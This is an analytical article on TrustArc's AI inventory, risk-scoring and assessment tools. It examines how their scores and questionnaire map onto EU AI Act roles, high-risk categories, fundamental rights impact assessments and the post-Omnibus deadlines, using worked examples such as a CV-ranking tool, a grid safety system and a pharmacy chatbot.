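# TrustArc's AI risk assessment and EU AI Act compliance tools

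## TrustArc and the EU AI Act duties its software addresses

TrustArc, based in Walnut Creek, California, sells privacy compliance software, legal research and certifications to other businesses. Its owner, the Dutch private equity firm Main Capital Partners, says TrustArc has more than 300 employees and more than 1,200 customers in over 25 countries, including Hewlett Packard Enterprise, Salesforce, Oracle, Samsung and Mattel. The users are mostly privacy, legal and compliance teams. Since 2024 TrustArc has also sold these teams tools for listing their company's AI systems, scoring the risks of those systems, working through an assessment questionnaire and following new AI laws.

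In Europe, most of those tasks are required by the EU AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages until August 2028. TrustArc worked on privacy law before it took up the Act, and ran a website seal business before that.

### From privacy seals to AI governance

TrustArc began in June 1997 as a Californian non-profit called TRUSTe. Websites that met TRUSTe's requirements on openness and consumer choice could display its privacy seal, which linked to a page on TRUSTe's site confirming that the certificate was valid. TRUSTe later added seals for children's websites, transatlantic data transfers, mobile apps and cloud services. In July 2008 it moved its assets into a for-profit corporation.

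In November 2014, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, announced a settlement with TRUSTe over its seals. TRUSTe's published programme requirements said that every seal holder had to be recertified each year. The FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of True Ultimate Standards Everywhere, Inc*, alleged that from 2006 until January 2013 TRUSTe did not keep to this, and that it conducted no annual review in over 1,000 instances. The complaint also alleged that after 2008 TRUSTe kept recertifying clients whose privacy policies still described it as an independent non-profit, in some cases until the autumn of 2013. TRUSTe had given clients that description to use.

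TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000. The order bars it from misrepresenting its certification process, its corporate status or who takes part in its programmes, and from giving other companies wording that misrepresents these things. TRUSTe also had to report in more detail on its children's privacy programme and keep the records for ten years. When the FTC announced the deal, it noted that each violation of a final order could bring a civil penalty of up to $16,000. The following March, the FTC (2015) reported that its commissioners had approved the final order 5–0.

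In its statement, TRUSTe (2014) attributed the missed reviews to clients on multi-year agreements, said they made up less than 10% of the reviews due in the period, and announced new controls. Combined with the FTC's count, that share implies that more than 10,000 reviews were due over about seven years. Chris Babel, then chief executive, told the Associated Press (2014) that "the vast majority" of the affected companies had a review every other year. Most reviews did take place, but the seal looked the same whether or not that year's review had been done, so visitors to a certified site couldn't tell.

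In a smaller case, TRUSTe settled with the New York attorney general in April 2017. According to the law firm Hunton, the attorney general alleged that TRUSTe had failed to scan "most or all" of 32 customers' websites for third-party tracking technology on pages for children.

The company took the name TrustArc in 2017 and kept TRUSTe as the brand for its certifications. In 2019 it bought Nymity, a Toronto firm that wrote summaries and comparisons of privacy laws. Bracy's *TrustArc acquires Nymity* described the deal as joining two of the most established vendors in the field. TrustArc's later AI chatbots draw their answers from Nymity's library.

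TrustArc (2024) first added AI to its product line on 27 March 2024, when it launched NymityAI and the TRUSTe Responsible AI Certification. NymityAI, initially in beta, was a chatbot that answered privacy questions from about 46,000 legal summaries and references and cited the entries it used. The certification applied the old seal model to AI governance. Its criteria came partly from the EU AI Act and the NIST AI RMF, the voluntary risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Late in 2024, TrustArc added AI risk columns, filters and exports to its data inventory, and a feature that drafts inventory records from a single prompt.

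TrustArc originally built its inventory for privacy work, so a team that already keeps one starts its AI register with many of its systems listed. The inventory may not include AI systems that handle no personal data.

On 18 December 2025, TrustArc made Arc generally available (TrustArc, 2025). Arc is a new version of the whole platform, with an AI assistant called Ask Arc that works across the modules.

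By then Bregal Sagemount had sold TrustArc to Main Capital Partners. Bregal Sagemount (2025) announced the sale on 20 October 2025 without disclosing terms. Miller Thomson, the buyer's Canadian law firm, dates the acquisition to 3 October in *Main Capital Partners acquires Trust Arc Inc*. Main Capital Partners' *In Conversation with Jason Wesbecher, CEO of TrustArc* (2026) also places the start of the "partnership" in October 2025. Main Capital plans to enlarge TrustArc partly by buying other software companies, so the set of modules may well change.

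### Roles and risk categories in the EU AI Act

A company's duties under the Act depend on its role and on the AI system's purpose. *Article 3*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, defines the roles. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its authority in a professional activity. If a retailer buys software to rank job applicants, the vendor is the provider and the retailer is the deployer. A retailer that builds the software itself and puts it to use under its own name holds both roles.

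A company's role can also change after it buys a system. The law firm Freshfields notes that, under Article 25, a deployer counts as the provider of a high-risk system if it adds its own name to the system, substantially modifies it, or puts a system that was not high-risk to a high-risk use. For example, a company that adapts a general chatbot to screen job applications could take on a provider's duties without writing any software.

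The Act forbids some practices, including social scoring, certain kinds of manipulation, and inferring employees' emotions at work except for medical or safety reasons. High-risk AI systems are lawful but carry the heaviest duties. Their providers must manage risk, control the quality of training data, write technical documentation, and show that the system meets the Act's requirements before it is sold. Their deployers must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and monitor it in use.

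The European Commission's *Article 6* sets out two ways an AI system can be classed as high-risk. The first covers AI that is a regulated product, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, if the product needs a third-party conformity assessment. The second covers the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, which fall into eight areas. These include biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment and access to essential services, according to *High-risk AI systems* by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. Most companies that use TrustArc to track office software will come under the Act through Annex III.

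Article 6(3) exempts an Annex III system from high-risk classification if it poses no significant risk of harm. A system may qualify if it performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of work a person has already completed, detects deviations from earlier decisions without replacing human review, or does preparatory work for an assessment. A tool that only converts CVs to a common layout could plausibly qualify. The retailer's ranking tool is high-risk because it scores applicants on their personal data, which is profiling, and an Annex III system that profiles people is always high-risk. In its draft examples, the European Commission also treats a job-matching system as high-risk when its recommendations affect which candidates employers see.

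A provider that relies on the exception must document why it considers the system not high-risk before the system goes on the market, and must register it. A deployer has good reason to ask the vendor for this document.

The transparency duties in Article 50 apply whether or not a system is high-risk, so they cover an ordinary customer service bot. People must be able to tell that they are dealing with a chatbot. Providers of generative systems must mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable way, and deployers must disclose deepfakes.

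### How an AI Act assessment differs from a DPIA

Privacy teams already know the data protection impact assessment (DPIA). Article 35 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires one before an organisation processes personal data in a way likely to pose a high risk to people, whether or not AI is involved. Classification under the AI Act instead starts with whether the product is an AI system and what purpose its provider intends for it, according to the European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems*.

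The AI Act has its own impact assessment, which is easy to confuse with a data protection impact assessment (DPIA). The European Commission's *Article 27* requires a fundamental rights impact assessment from public bodies, from private entities that provide public services, and from deployers of AI for credit scoring or pricing life and health insurance. The deployer describes the process in which it will use the system, the period and frequency of use, the groups affected, the specific harms they face, the human oversight, and its response if the harms occur, including how people can complain. It then notifies the market surveillance authority of the results. A DPIA normally stays in the company's files unless a high risk remains that the company cannot reduce.

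The two duties overlap without coinciding:

- The retailer ranking applicants will in practice need a DPIA. It needs no fundamental rights impact assessment, because it is a private company providing no public service.
- A bank that scores loan applicants with AI needs both.
- An electricity company whose AI safety component keeps the grid stable has a high-risk system. If the system processes no personal data it needs no DPIA, and Article 27 exempts critical infrastructure from the fundamental rights assessment.

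When a deployer must complete both a DPIA and a fundamental rights assessment, the DPIA can cover part of the fundamental rights assessment but never all of it, according to the German law firm activeMind.legal. A 2026 amendment to Article 27 expressly lets the deployer cross-refer to the DPIA or copy in the relevant parts. The deployer must still submit its answers on a template that the EU's AI Office is to develop. A questionnaire from TrustArc or any other vendor can gather the material for that filing but cannot replace it.

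### Dates after the Digital Omnibus

The Act's rules for Annex III systems were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The EU postponed that date with the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law published in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the postponement to delays in preparing technical standards and in establishing the national authorities meant to supervise the rules. The dates below follow that regulation and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

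| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Original prohibitions; AI literacy duty |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties; enforcement of the rules already in application |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans on AI that generates non-consensual intimate imagery or child sexual abuse material; marking of synthetic content by systems on the market before 2 August 2026 |
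| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for Annex III systems, including the fundamental rights impact assessment |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products |

TrustArc's current sales page, *AI governance, from regulation to proof*, correctly gives 2 August 2026 for the transparency duties and 2 December 2027 for the Annex III duties. It omits the 2028 date, which matters to makers of medical devices, and the extra four months that older generative systems had for marking their output. The Slovenian regulator AKOS points out that this extension never covered the other transparency duties, such as those for chatbots and deepfakes. Templates and internal policies from before July 2026 are also worth checking, since they may still contain the old high-risk deadline.

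Under the Omnibus, a high-risk system that reached the market before its deadline comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The market date is the day the first unit of that type and model went on sale. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. If the retailer launched a ranking tool in 2026, it could stay outside the high-risk rules indefinitely unless it had a major redesign, for example in 2028. An inventory of AI systems is therefore much more useful if it records both the launch date and later design changes.

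The AI literacy duty also became lighter. Companies must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, whereas the original text required them to ensure a sufficient level of understanding.

### The modules and their tasks

TrustArc spreads this work over several modules, most of them older than its AI business. By late 2024, PrivacyCentral covered more than 19,000 controls from over 130 privacy and security laws. TrustArc's sales page lists Nymity Research, Assessment Manager, PrivacyCentral and the certification as supporting AI governance. It omits Data Mapping & Risk Manager, although a compliance team has to start with the inventory.

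| Module or service | Task |
|---|---|
| Data Mapping & Risk Manager | Holds records of systems, business processes and vendors, shows which of them use AI, and scores their risk |
| Assessment Manager | Sends out, scores and stores questionnaires, including AI risk assessments |
| PrivacyCentral | Tracks a company's controls against the requirements of many laws and follows the repair of gaps |
| Nymity Research | Supplies legal summaries and comparisons; its chatbot, NymityAI, answers questions from them |
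| Ask Arc | Answers questions inside the Arc platform, creates records and starts assessments |
| TRUSTe Responsible AI Certification | Reviews a company's AI governance against TrustArc's published criteria |

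## Recording AI systems and deciding which assessment each needs

A compliance team records its AI systems in the Data Mapping & Risk Manager, TrustArc's inventory module. TrustArc gives each record an AI risk score and uses it to recommend one of three questionnaires. The score depends mostly on the personal data a system handles, while the EU AI Act classifies a system by its intended purpose. A system can therefore score Low in TrustArc and still be high-risk under the Act, or the reverse.

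### What goes into a record

The inventory contains system, third-party, company and business process records, according to TrustArc's *Hub Key Features*. The retailer that buys software to rank job applicants has a system record for the software, a third-party record for its vendor, a company record for itself and a business process record for recruitment.

The team creates the company and third-party records first, because every system needs an owner. It then fills in the system record. TrustArc's *Creating a System Record using AI* describes tabs for details, subjects and recipients, data and controls, risk and assessments, and contacts. The business process record comes last because it must link to at least one system. For one of its templates, TrustArc copies the data types and purposes from the linked system and the user removes any that don't apply, so a mistake in the system record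 can easily carry over.

Six fields determine the AI score. One is the AI usage indicator, which users can set to Yes, No or Unknown, or leave blank. The other five can add risk factors:

- processing purposes, such as recruitment or fraud detection
- data elements, meaning the kinds of data, such as names or health records
- data subjects, such as job applicants or patients
- volume of data subjects, meaning how many people the data covers
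- data volume

TrustArc's help pages don't list which data elements or data subjects count as risk factors, or give a threshold for a large volume. It is also unclear whether two sensitive data elements count as one risk factor or two. TrustArc's *Creating a Processing Purpose* explains that a company assigns a risk level to any purpose it adds, so a purpose with a high level probably counts as a risk factor. An AI purpose can't count as one just because it is an AI purpose, because TrustArc's scoring matrix has a row for records with an AI purpose and no risk factors.

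### How scores pass to vendors and company entities

TrustArc calculates a business process's score from its linked systems and the range of people involved. A vendor gets the highest score of any system it owns, and a company entity gets the highest score among its systems and business processes. These rules come from TrustArc's *Data Processing Inherent Risk*, which mainly concerns a separate privacy score. They probably apply to the AI score too, since TrustArc also calculates an AI score for third parties.

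A vendor's score is the highest score among the systems it supplies. If its payroll system and holiday planner score Low but its ranking tool scores High, the vendor scores High. An average would hide the one system that needs attention. The drawback is that a vendor with one High system gets the same score as a vendor with thirty.

The choice of owner also affects which record receives a system's score. The owner is either a company in the customer's own group or a third party. If the retailer names the vendor as owner of the ranking tool, the tool's score goes to the vendor's record. It reaches the retailer's own company record only through a business process, such as recruitment, that the retailer owns and has linked to the tool. Without that link, the retailer could have a Low score while using a system scored High.

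### The AI inherent risk matrix

Inherent risk is the risk before the company accounts for any safeguards. The table is based on TrustArc's *AI Inherent Risk*, with severity and likelihood in brackets after each score.

| AI purpose selected | AI usage indicator | Risk factors | AI risk score | Recommended assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 2 or more | High (High, Possible) | EU AI Risk Assessment, for EEA locations |
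| Yes | Yes | 1 | Medium (Medium-High, Possible) | AI Risk Assessment |
| Yes | Yes | 0 | Low (Low, Unlikely) | AI Use Questionnaire |
| Yes | No | Any number | Low (Low, Rare) | None |
| Yes | Unknown | 2 or more | High (High, Possible) | AI Use Questionnaire |
| Yes | Unknown | 1 | Medium (Medium-Low, Possible) | AI Use Questionnaire |
| Yes | Unknown | 0 | Low (Low, Unlikely) | AI Use Questionnaire |
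| Yes | Blank | Any number | Incomplete | None until a user fills in the indicator |
| No | Yes | 2 or more | Medium (Medium-High, Possible) | AI Risk Assessment |
| No | Yes | 1 | Medium (Medium, Unlikely) | AI Use Questionnaire |
| No | Yes | 0 | Low (Low, Rare) | AI Use Questionnaire |
| No | No or blank | Any number | No AI risk | None |

In the matrix, TrustArc recommends the EU AI Risk Assessment for systems with a location in the European Economic Area (EEA), which is the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, but lists no alternative for a High system elsewhere. The matrix also doesn't define "location", and system records have separate fields for where the company hosts the data and where the data subjects are. If TrustArc means the hosting location, a French retailer whose ranking tool runs on servers in Virginia might not get the EU questionnaire, although the Act applies to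 the retailer.

TrustArc also doesn't give a clear result for Unknown when a record has no AI purpose. It groups "Yes or Unknown" together for these records but gives scores only for Yes.

### Three systems under the matrix and the Act

In the cases below, the team selected an AI purpose, set the AI usage indicator to Yes, entered a location that counts as an EEA location under any reading of that term, and left the calculated score unchanged. These details and the risk factors are assumptions.

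| System | Assumed risk factors | TrustArc's result | Status under the Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool that ranks job applicants by their CVs | Two: data elements (details in the CVs) and volume of data subjects (thousands of applicants) | High; EU AI Risk Assessment | High-risk |
| AI that shuts down part of an electricity grid when it detects a dangerous fault | None: it processes only equipment readings | Low; AI Use Questionnaire | High-risk |
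| Pharmacy chain's text chatbot for questions about orders | Two: data elements (health data) and volume of data subjects (many customers) | High; EU AI Risk Assessment | Transparency duties |

TrustArc's result for the CV tool fits the Act, though partly by luck. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) places a system under Annex III based only on whether its intended purpose includes one of the listed uses, so the number of applicants is irrelevant. A small employer with 50 applicants a year might have only one risk factor, which would lead TrustArc to rate its tool Medium and assign the general AI Risk Assessment, even though the tool would still be high-risk under the Act.

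The opposite can happen with other recruitment software. The European Commission's *Employment* page exempts a tool that only schedules interviews, even if it records candidates' requests for sign language interpretation or other adjustments. Those requests can reveal a disability, so TrustArc might well count them as a risk factor. If it also handled thousands of candidates, the scheduler would then score High too. The two tools differ in whether they affect who gets the job, and none of the five risk-factor fields directly records that.

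The grid system may be high-risk because Annex III covers AI safety components in the supply of electricity. The European Commission's draft adds two conditions. The AI must directly protect the infrastructure against physical harm or damage, and its user must be an organisation that a member state has identified as a critical entity under a separate EU directive. If both conditions are met and no independent backup offers the same protection, as this case assumes, the system is high-risk even if it processes no personal data.

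TrustArc's five fields come from privacy work, so they cover little that is relevant to this system. If its many sensor readings counted under data volume, the system would have one factor and rise to Medium, but it would still get the general questionnaire.

TrustArc's High score for the pharmacy's chatbot is above the chatbot's legal risk category. In this example, the chatbot answers questions about orders and deliveries, and customers mention their illnesses and medicines in their messages. The chatbot does not diagnose, is not a medical device, and plays no part in decisions about insurance or public benefits. It therefore has no Annex III use, and the pharmacy mainly has transparency duties. The High score is still a useful privacy warning, because processing health data on this scale may well require a DPIA.

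A new feature could change a system's legal category without changing its TrustArc score. The European Commission treats software that infers callers' emotions from their voices as high-risk, including when a call centre uses it to decide when to bring in a human agent. If the pharmacy added such a feature to a voice version of its bot, the bot would become high-risk under the Act, but its TrustArc score would stay High.

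The grid error is more serious because the grid operator could overlook the strictest duties the Act places on permitted systems. The pharmacy only loses time to a questionnaire it may not need.

### How data entry changes the result

The same ranking tool, with the same two risk factors, can score differently depending on who fills in the record. If an HR manager selects an AI purpose but sets the AI usage indicator to No, because the vendor's brochure describes the tool only as "smart matching", the tool scores Low and TrustArc recommends no AI assessment, although a DPIA may still be needed based on the separate privacy score. If a colleague sets the indicator to Yes but selects only an ordinary recruitment purpose, the tool scores Medium and TrustArc recommends the general AI Risk Assessment.

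A record that has an AI purpose but a No for whether the product uses AI is nearly contradictory, so such records are worth looking for. Staff who aren't sure whether a product uses AI should choose Unknown. The score then stays High if the record has an AI purpose and two factors, and TrustArc recommends the AI Use Questionnaire.

Blank fields are a bigger problem because a record with no AI purpose and a blank indicator gets the result "No AI risk", the same as a system that someone has checked and marked No. Many records from before TrustArc added its AI features probably have both fields blank. A company with a large, old privacy inventory could therefore find its AI view empty even if it uses AI.

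The scores are provisional, which is a reasonable reply to much of this criticism. TrustArc shows each score in a muted colour with the label "Needs Review" until a user confirms or changes it. A reviewer who knows Annex III can raise the grid system to High and add a note explaining why.

That works only if reviewers know the Act and check Low scores as carefully as High ones. The product is more likely to draw their attention to High scores, because high risk triggers follow-up assessments, according to TrustArc's page for *Data Mapping & Risk Manager*. TrustArc also doesn't explain whether changing a score by hand changes the recommended questionnaire, so the team may have to select the EU assessment manually.

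A company could try to make the score reflect Annex III by creating its own purposes, such as "safety component in critical infrastructure", and giving them a high risk level. If TrustArc counts that as one risk factor, the grid system moves up to Medium but would still need one more risk factor to qualify for the EU AI Risk Assessment.

### ServiceNow's sequence

ServiceNow, a US company that sells workflow software, raises the legal question earlier. According to its *Assessment templates reference*, a company starts an EU AI Act assessment when a system may be subject to the Act, especially if it could be high-risk. The answers determine whether the company goes on to a full conformity assessment, which checks a high-risk system against the Act's requirements, or to a fundamental rights impact assessment.

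This order doesn't depend on personal data, so it suits the grid system much better, but someone must still notice that the Act may apply. ServiceNow supplies the templates as drafts, which an administrator must publish before anyone can use them. For the general AI impact assessment, customers must also write their own rules for turning answers into risks and controls. A retailer that has bought a ranking tool should not need to do the conformity assessment itself, since the Act gives that duty to the provider.

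TrustArc's customers can follow a similar order by checking each system against Annex III before looking at its score. They could record the result in the notes TrustArc lets reviewers add.

### How hard classification is

Checking Annex III first helps only if the team can tell which category a system belongs to. In March 2023, while the EU was still negotiating the Act, the German organisation appliedAI tried to classify more than 100 AI systems used in companies. It classified 18% as high-risk and 42% as low-risk, and could not clearly classify the other 40% (*AI Act*, 2023). The true high-risk share could have been anywhere from 18% to 58%. The unclear cases appliedAI discusses concern critical infrastructure, employment and law enforcement.

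Those figures are out of date. The study used drafts of the Act and did not consider the Article 6(3) exemption, as the appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risk Classification Database* notes. The systems came mostly from industry, with a bias toward Germany and the EU. A lack of information about some of them contributed to the unclear results.

After the Act entered into force, the appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?* classified the riskiest use of AI at each of 628 German AI startups. Sixty-nine of them, or 11%, could not be conclusively classified, and about a quarter of the other 559 were high-risk. The samples and methods differed from those behind the earlier 40% figure, so the fall to 11% doesn't show that classification became easier. Even specialists working from the final law had dozens of unresolved cases, and a privacy team with a few hundred systems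 should expect some too.

The European Commission's guidelines should settle some of these. The Commission published a draft on 19 May 2026, with examples of systems that are and aren't high-risk. The consultation ran until 23 July, and the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026, according to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026). The Commission's website still lists the text as a draft, so it isn't binding, but the newsletter predicts that it will influence how national authorities interpret Article 6 from 2027.

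Some of the European Commission's examples are hard to tell apart. The Commission counts AI that detects anomalies in grid data as high-risk when it supports decisions on critical functions such as load distribution or shutdown. It doesn't count the AI as high-risk when a human operator is meant to check the anomalies, because that system only "exists to enrich the decision-making process". An engineer could accurately describe the same software either way. Elsewhere in the draft, the Commission says human involvement has no effect on whether a system falls under Annex III, which makes the operator's role in the second example harder to interpret.

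A team that classifies a system now should record the intended purpose it relied on, the Commission example it considered closest, and the version of the guidelines it used, so that it can find the decisions it needs to revisit when the final text appears.

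## Completing the AI risk assessment and seeking certification

Once a system has an AI risk score, the team fills in a questionnaire in Assessment Manager, and TrustArc turns the answers into a percentage that reflects how many safeguards the team reports having. This percentage can't show that the system complies with the EU AI Act, because the public questionnaire doesn't establish whether the system is prohibited or high-risk.

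TrustArc released that questionnaire, the *AI Risk Assessment*, as a template in January 2025. TrustArc recommends this general form mostly for systems it scores Medium. The introduction describes it as a self-assessment that offers "an initial approach to the evaluation of a trustworthy AI", with no guarantee.

### What the template covers

The template has ten sections and 60 questions, about 50 of them scored. Theinside numbering runs to 61 because there is no question 7. For many questions, TrustArc lists the matching part of the NIST AI RMF, the matching article of the EU AI Act, or both.

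| Section | Questions | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|
| AI System Information | 1–6 | Name, company's role, intended purpose |
| Human and Stakeholder Involvement | 8–16 | Staff duties, training, human oversight |
| Valid and Reliable AI | 17–19 | Effects on people, society and the environment |
| Safety and Reliability of AI | 20–22 | Risk tolerance, threats, misuse |
| Secure and Resilient AI | 23–28 | Security testing, incidents, accuracy |
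| Explainable and Interpretable AI | 29–34 | Traceability, logs, explanations |
| Privacy and Data Governance | 35–43 | Data quality, personal data, individual rights |
| Fairness and Unbiased AI | 44–50 | Bias in data, design and results |
| Transparent and Accountable AI | 51–57 | Information for users, deployers and outsiders |
| AI Accountability | 58–61 | Risk management, audits, regular checks |

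Questions 2 to 4 cover the company's role. The team chooses provider, deployer, distributor, importer or other, then states whether the company has put its own name on the system, changed its purpose or substantially modified it. TrustArc warns that any of these actions may make the company a provider, a useful reminder for the retailer that bought a tool to rank job applicants. But the published form has the same scored questions for every role, so a deployer must also answer questions about how the vendor designed and trained the system.

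Question 6 is more likely to confuse people. It equates "general purpose AI Model" with "GenAI" and asks whether the company's *system* is one, even though the Act regulates models and systems separately. A pharmacy's chatbot built on another company's general-purpose model is a system, so the right answer is No, but many people would tick Yes because the chatbot generates text.

### Human oversight

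Questions 11 to 16 concern oversight. They cover whether people can oversee the system in proportion to its risks, whether staff know how to interpret its output, whether the company has documented when a person must step in, whether reviewers have the expertise and authority to override the AI, and whether the review includes the views of people whose data the system uses.

In question 12, TrustArc scores the level of human control:

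- self-learning or autonomous system: 1
- human in the loop: 2
- human on the loop: 3
- human in command: 4

Under the usual definitions, a human in the loop can intervene in each decision. A human on the loop monitors the system as it runs and can step in. A human in command oversees the system's overall use and decides when to use it. TrustArc therefore gives fewer points for closer control of individual decisions. The retailer gets 2 points if a recruiter approves every rejection its tool proposes, and 3 if the tool rejects applicants by itself while a manager watches a dashboard.

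TrustArc doesn't explain this order. It might make sense for a fast system whose operators would otherwise approve hundreds of outputs without reading them, but it is hard to defend for hiring. The levels also overlap, since the same retailer could have a recruiter who approves each rejection and a director who can switch the tool off. The effect on the overall score is only about half a percentage point, so the bigger danger is that a team reads the scale as advice and moves its reviewers further from the decisions.

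### Data governance and bias

The data questions cover the company's data policy, the personal data involved and the legal basis for using it, privacy risk assessments, notice to individuals, and data from third parties. Question 42 asks whether the development data is up to date, complete and representative.

Questions 44 to 50 cover bias in the training data and the algorithm's design, the range of people the data represents, staff training, testing over the system's life, and correcting problems. Question 47 asks whether the company has documented the demographics of the people who designed and developed the system.

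All the bias questions are about procedures. The retailer can answer Yes to testing for bias without entering any results, such as the share of men and women the tool recommends for interview. In some of its guidance notes, TrustArc requests descriptions or documents, but the score depends only on the answer. TrustArc's separate *AI Evidence Analyzer FAQs* describe an AI tool that rates uploaded evidence.

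### How the answers become a score

For every scored question except question 12, Yes scores 4, No scores 0, and Not Applicable is left out of the calculation. A company that has trained half its reviewers has to choose between full marks and none. There is also no "Don't know" option, so a deployer that doesn't know whether its vendor tested for bias may well choose Not Applicable, which doesn't lower its score.

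TrustArc's *Data Processing Residual Risk* gives two formulas:

Control effectiveness = average of the applicable answers ÷ 4

Residual risk = inherent risk − control effectiveness

The help page covers data-processing risk, TrustArc's privacy score. The formulas probably apply to AI risk too, because the AI template uses the same 0-to-4 scale and TrustArc also calculates residual AI risk after an assessment.

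To keep the arithmetic simple, this example leaves out question 12. Suppose the retailer answers 50 questions, with 40 Yes, 5 No and 5 Not Applicable. The Yes answers total 160 points. Dividing 160 by the 45 applicable questions gives an average of 3.56, and dividing that by 4 gives a control effectiveness of 89%.

If someone changes the five No answers to Not Applicable, the same 160 points are divided by 40 questions. The average becomes 4 and control effectiveness becomes 100%, even though the retailer has added no safeguards. Some Not Applicable answers are legitimate, so a reviewer needs to see a reason for each one and compare how many each system has.

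A plain average also gives every safeguard the same weight. With 45 applicable questions, each No lowers the score by 2.2 percentage points. The retailer's score drops by that much whether its recruiters have no power to override the ranking tool (question 15) or nobody has recorded the developers' demographics (question 47). The Act has no rule about recording developers' demographics, but it requires deployers of high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the authority to carry it out, so the missing override could itself be a breach.

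Splitting the score into categories can make this worse. TrustArc labels each scored question with one of seven qualities, such as "Safe" or "Fair with Risk of Harmful Bias Managed". The Safe label covers 11 scored questions, including the one on overriding the AI, and the fairness label covers 7. If TrustArc averages each category the same way and every other answer earns full marks, the missing override lowers the Safe score by 9 points, and the missing demographic records lower the fairness score by 14.

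A simpler flaw is that questions 30 and 31 ask, in almost the same words, whether the company can trace the data behind a decision. A company that can't do this loses points twice.

### From control effectiveness to residual risk

TrustArc's help pages don't show how the subtraction produces a residual risk of High, Medium or Low. TrustArc gives inherent risk as a label, so "High minus 89%" can't be calculated until the label is converted to a number. The result depends heavily on the scale. Subtracting a control effectiveness of 89%, or 0.89, would cancel most of the inherent risk on a scale from 0 to 1, but would remove less than one point on a scale from 1 to 5.

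A customer can find out how many No answers change the label by completing the assessment for a dummy record several times, with more No answers each time. Until then, it can't explain to a regulator or its board why a system moved from High to Low.

As with inherent risk, a vendor or company entity's residual risk score is the highest among its records. For a company entity, however, TrustArc counts only the systems and business processes that have a completed assessment. If the retailer assesses its spam filter but puts off the ranking tool, its company record could show Low residual risk because the riskiest system isn't counted.

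### The AI risk report and action plan

After the team has reviewed the inherent risk score and completed the assessment, it can download an AI risk report as a PDF. TrustArc describes four parts:

- a risk summary, with the severity and likelihood of the main risks
- a control effectiveness summary, with a percentage and the actions needed in weak areas
- a record summary, with the key data from the assessment
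- an action plan, which lists tasks and priorities for closing the gaps

The report also breaks down control effectiveness by the seven categories. TrustArc intends it for company leaders who want to know how much AI risk they carry.

The action plan is probably more useful than the percentage because it can list the missing safeguard. According to TrustArc's *Assessment Manager*, the module can also turn answers into follow-up tasks, assign them to named people and repeat an assessment on a schedule. A false "Yes" or "Not Applicable" presumably creates no task, so it would distort both the plan and the score.

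The retailer could put the missing override at the top of its plan, whatever priority TrustArc suggests. It would then let recruiters change a ranking and test that they can do so before changing the answer to Yes.

### How well the template matches the EU AI Act

TrustArc's labels refer to Articles 3, 9 to 15, 26, 27, 50 and 86 of the Act. Some fit well. For example, question 55 covers whether users know they are dealing with an AI system, which is the main transparency duty for the pharmacy's chatbot. But no question labelled Article 50 covers that article's duties on synthetic content and deepfakes.

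Other EU AI Act labels are missing or oddly placed. Question 42 is about representative training data, which Article 10 requires for high-risk systems, but it has no EU AI Act label. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions. TrustArc attaches it to a question about privacy rights such as access and erasure, and to one about communicating with outsiders, but not to question 34, which is about explaining the AI's decisions. A team that filters the form by article would miss relevant answers.

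The gap between TrustArc's assessment and the EU AI Act is widest for Article 27, which requires certain deployers, including banks that use AI for credit scoring, to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. TrustArc labels two questions with this article. Question 17 asks whether the company has "mechanisms" to identify and assess the system's effects, and question 18 asks whether it reassesses negative effects after significant changes. A bank could answer Yes to both without describing any harm to a loan applicant.

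The table compares the contents of Article 27, as the European Commission publishes it, with the nearest material anywhere in the template.

| Article 27 requires | Nearest material in the template |
|---|---|
| The deployer's processes in which it will use the system | Intended purpose (question 5), but not the process |
| Period and frequency of use | None |
| Groups of people likely to be affected | A suggestion in question 17 to consider who could be harmed |
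| Specific risks of harm to those groups | Suggestions in question 17 to consider what harm could arise, when and how |
| Human oversight, following the provider's instructions | A description of oversight measures (question 11) |
| Response if harm occurs, including governance and complaints | Mitigation (19), incident response (26) and outside enquiries (57) |

A careful bank could write much of what it needs in the comments. It would still have to add the process, period and frequency, and transfer everything to the official questionnaire. The European Commission has begun consulting on a draft of that questionnaire, according to *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*.

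Other public bodies have avoided a single average. *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026) describes a method for EU-funded researchers that rates the likelihood and severity of harm to each right on four levels. It uses no numeric scores and doesn't average across rights, so good data security can't make up for discrimination. The method appears to be the one in *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026), a note the Commission published with a disclaimer that it is not official EU guidance. In October 2026, APDCAT, the Catalan data protection authority, released a free desktop tool that rates four risk indicators for each affected right (Rijo, 2026, *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights*). A bank could use either approach for the analysis and keep TrustArc for assigning tasks.

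The template has no question about the practices the Act prohibits, the high-risk rules in Article 6, or the uses in Annex III. The closest is question 8, on whether the company has reviewed all the regulations that could affect the system. An employer could break the Act's ban on emotion recognition at work by analysing its office staff through their webcams and still get a control effectiveness of 100%, if it had good security, documentation and training and answered Yes to question 8 after a poor review.

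The *AI Risk Assessment Template* from Osano, a rival privacy software company, is meant to help users determine a system's risk category, including whether the system is prohibited or exempt.

TrustArc may do the same in its EU AI Risk Assessment, which it lists separately from the general one. There appears to be no public copy, so a buyer should ask to see it before signing. Even if the EU assessment covers Annex III thoroughly, a small employer's ranking tool that scored Medium would still get the general form, because TrustArc recommends the EU assessment only for systems that already score High.

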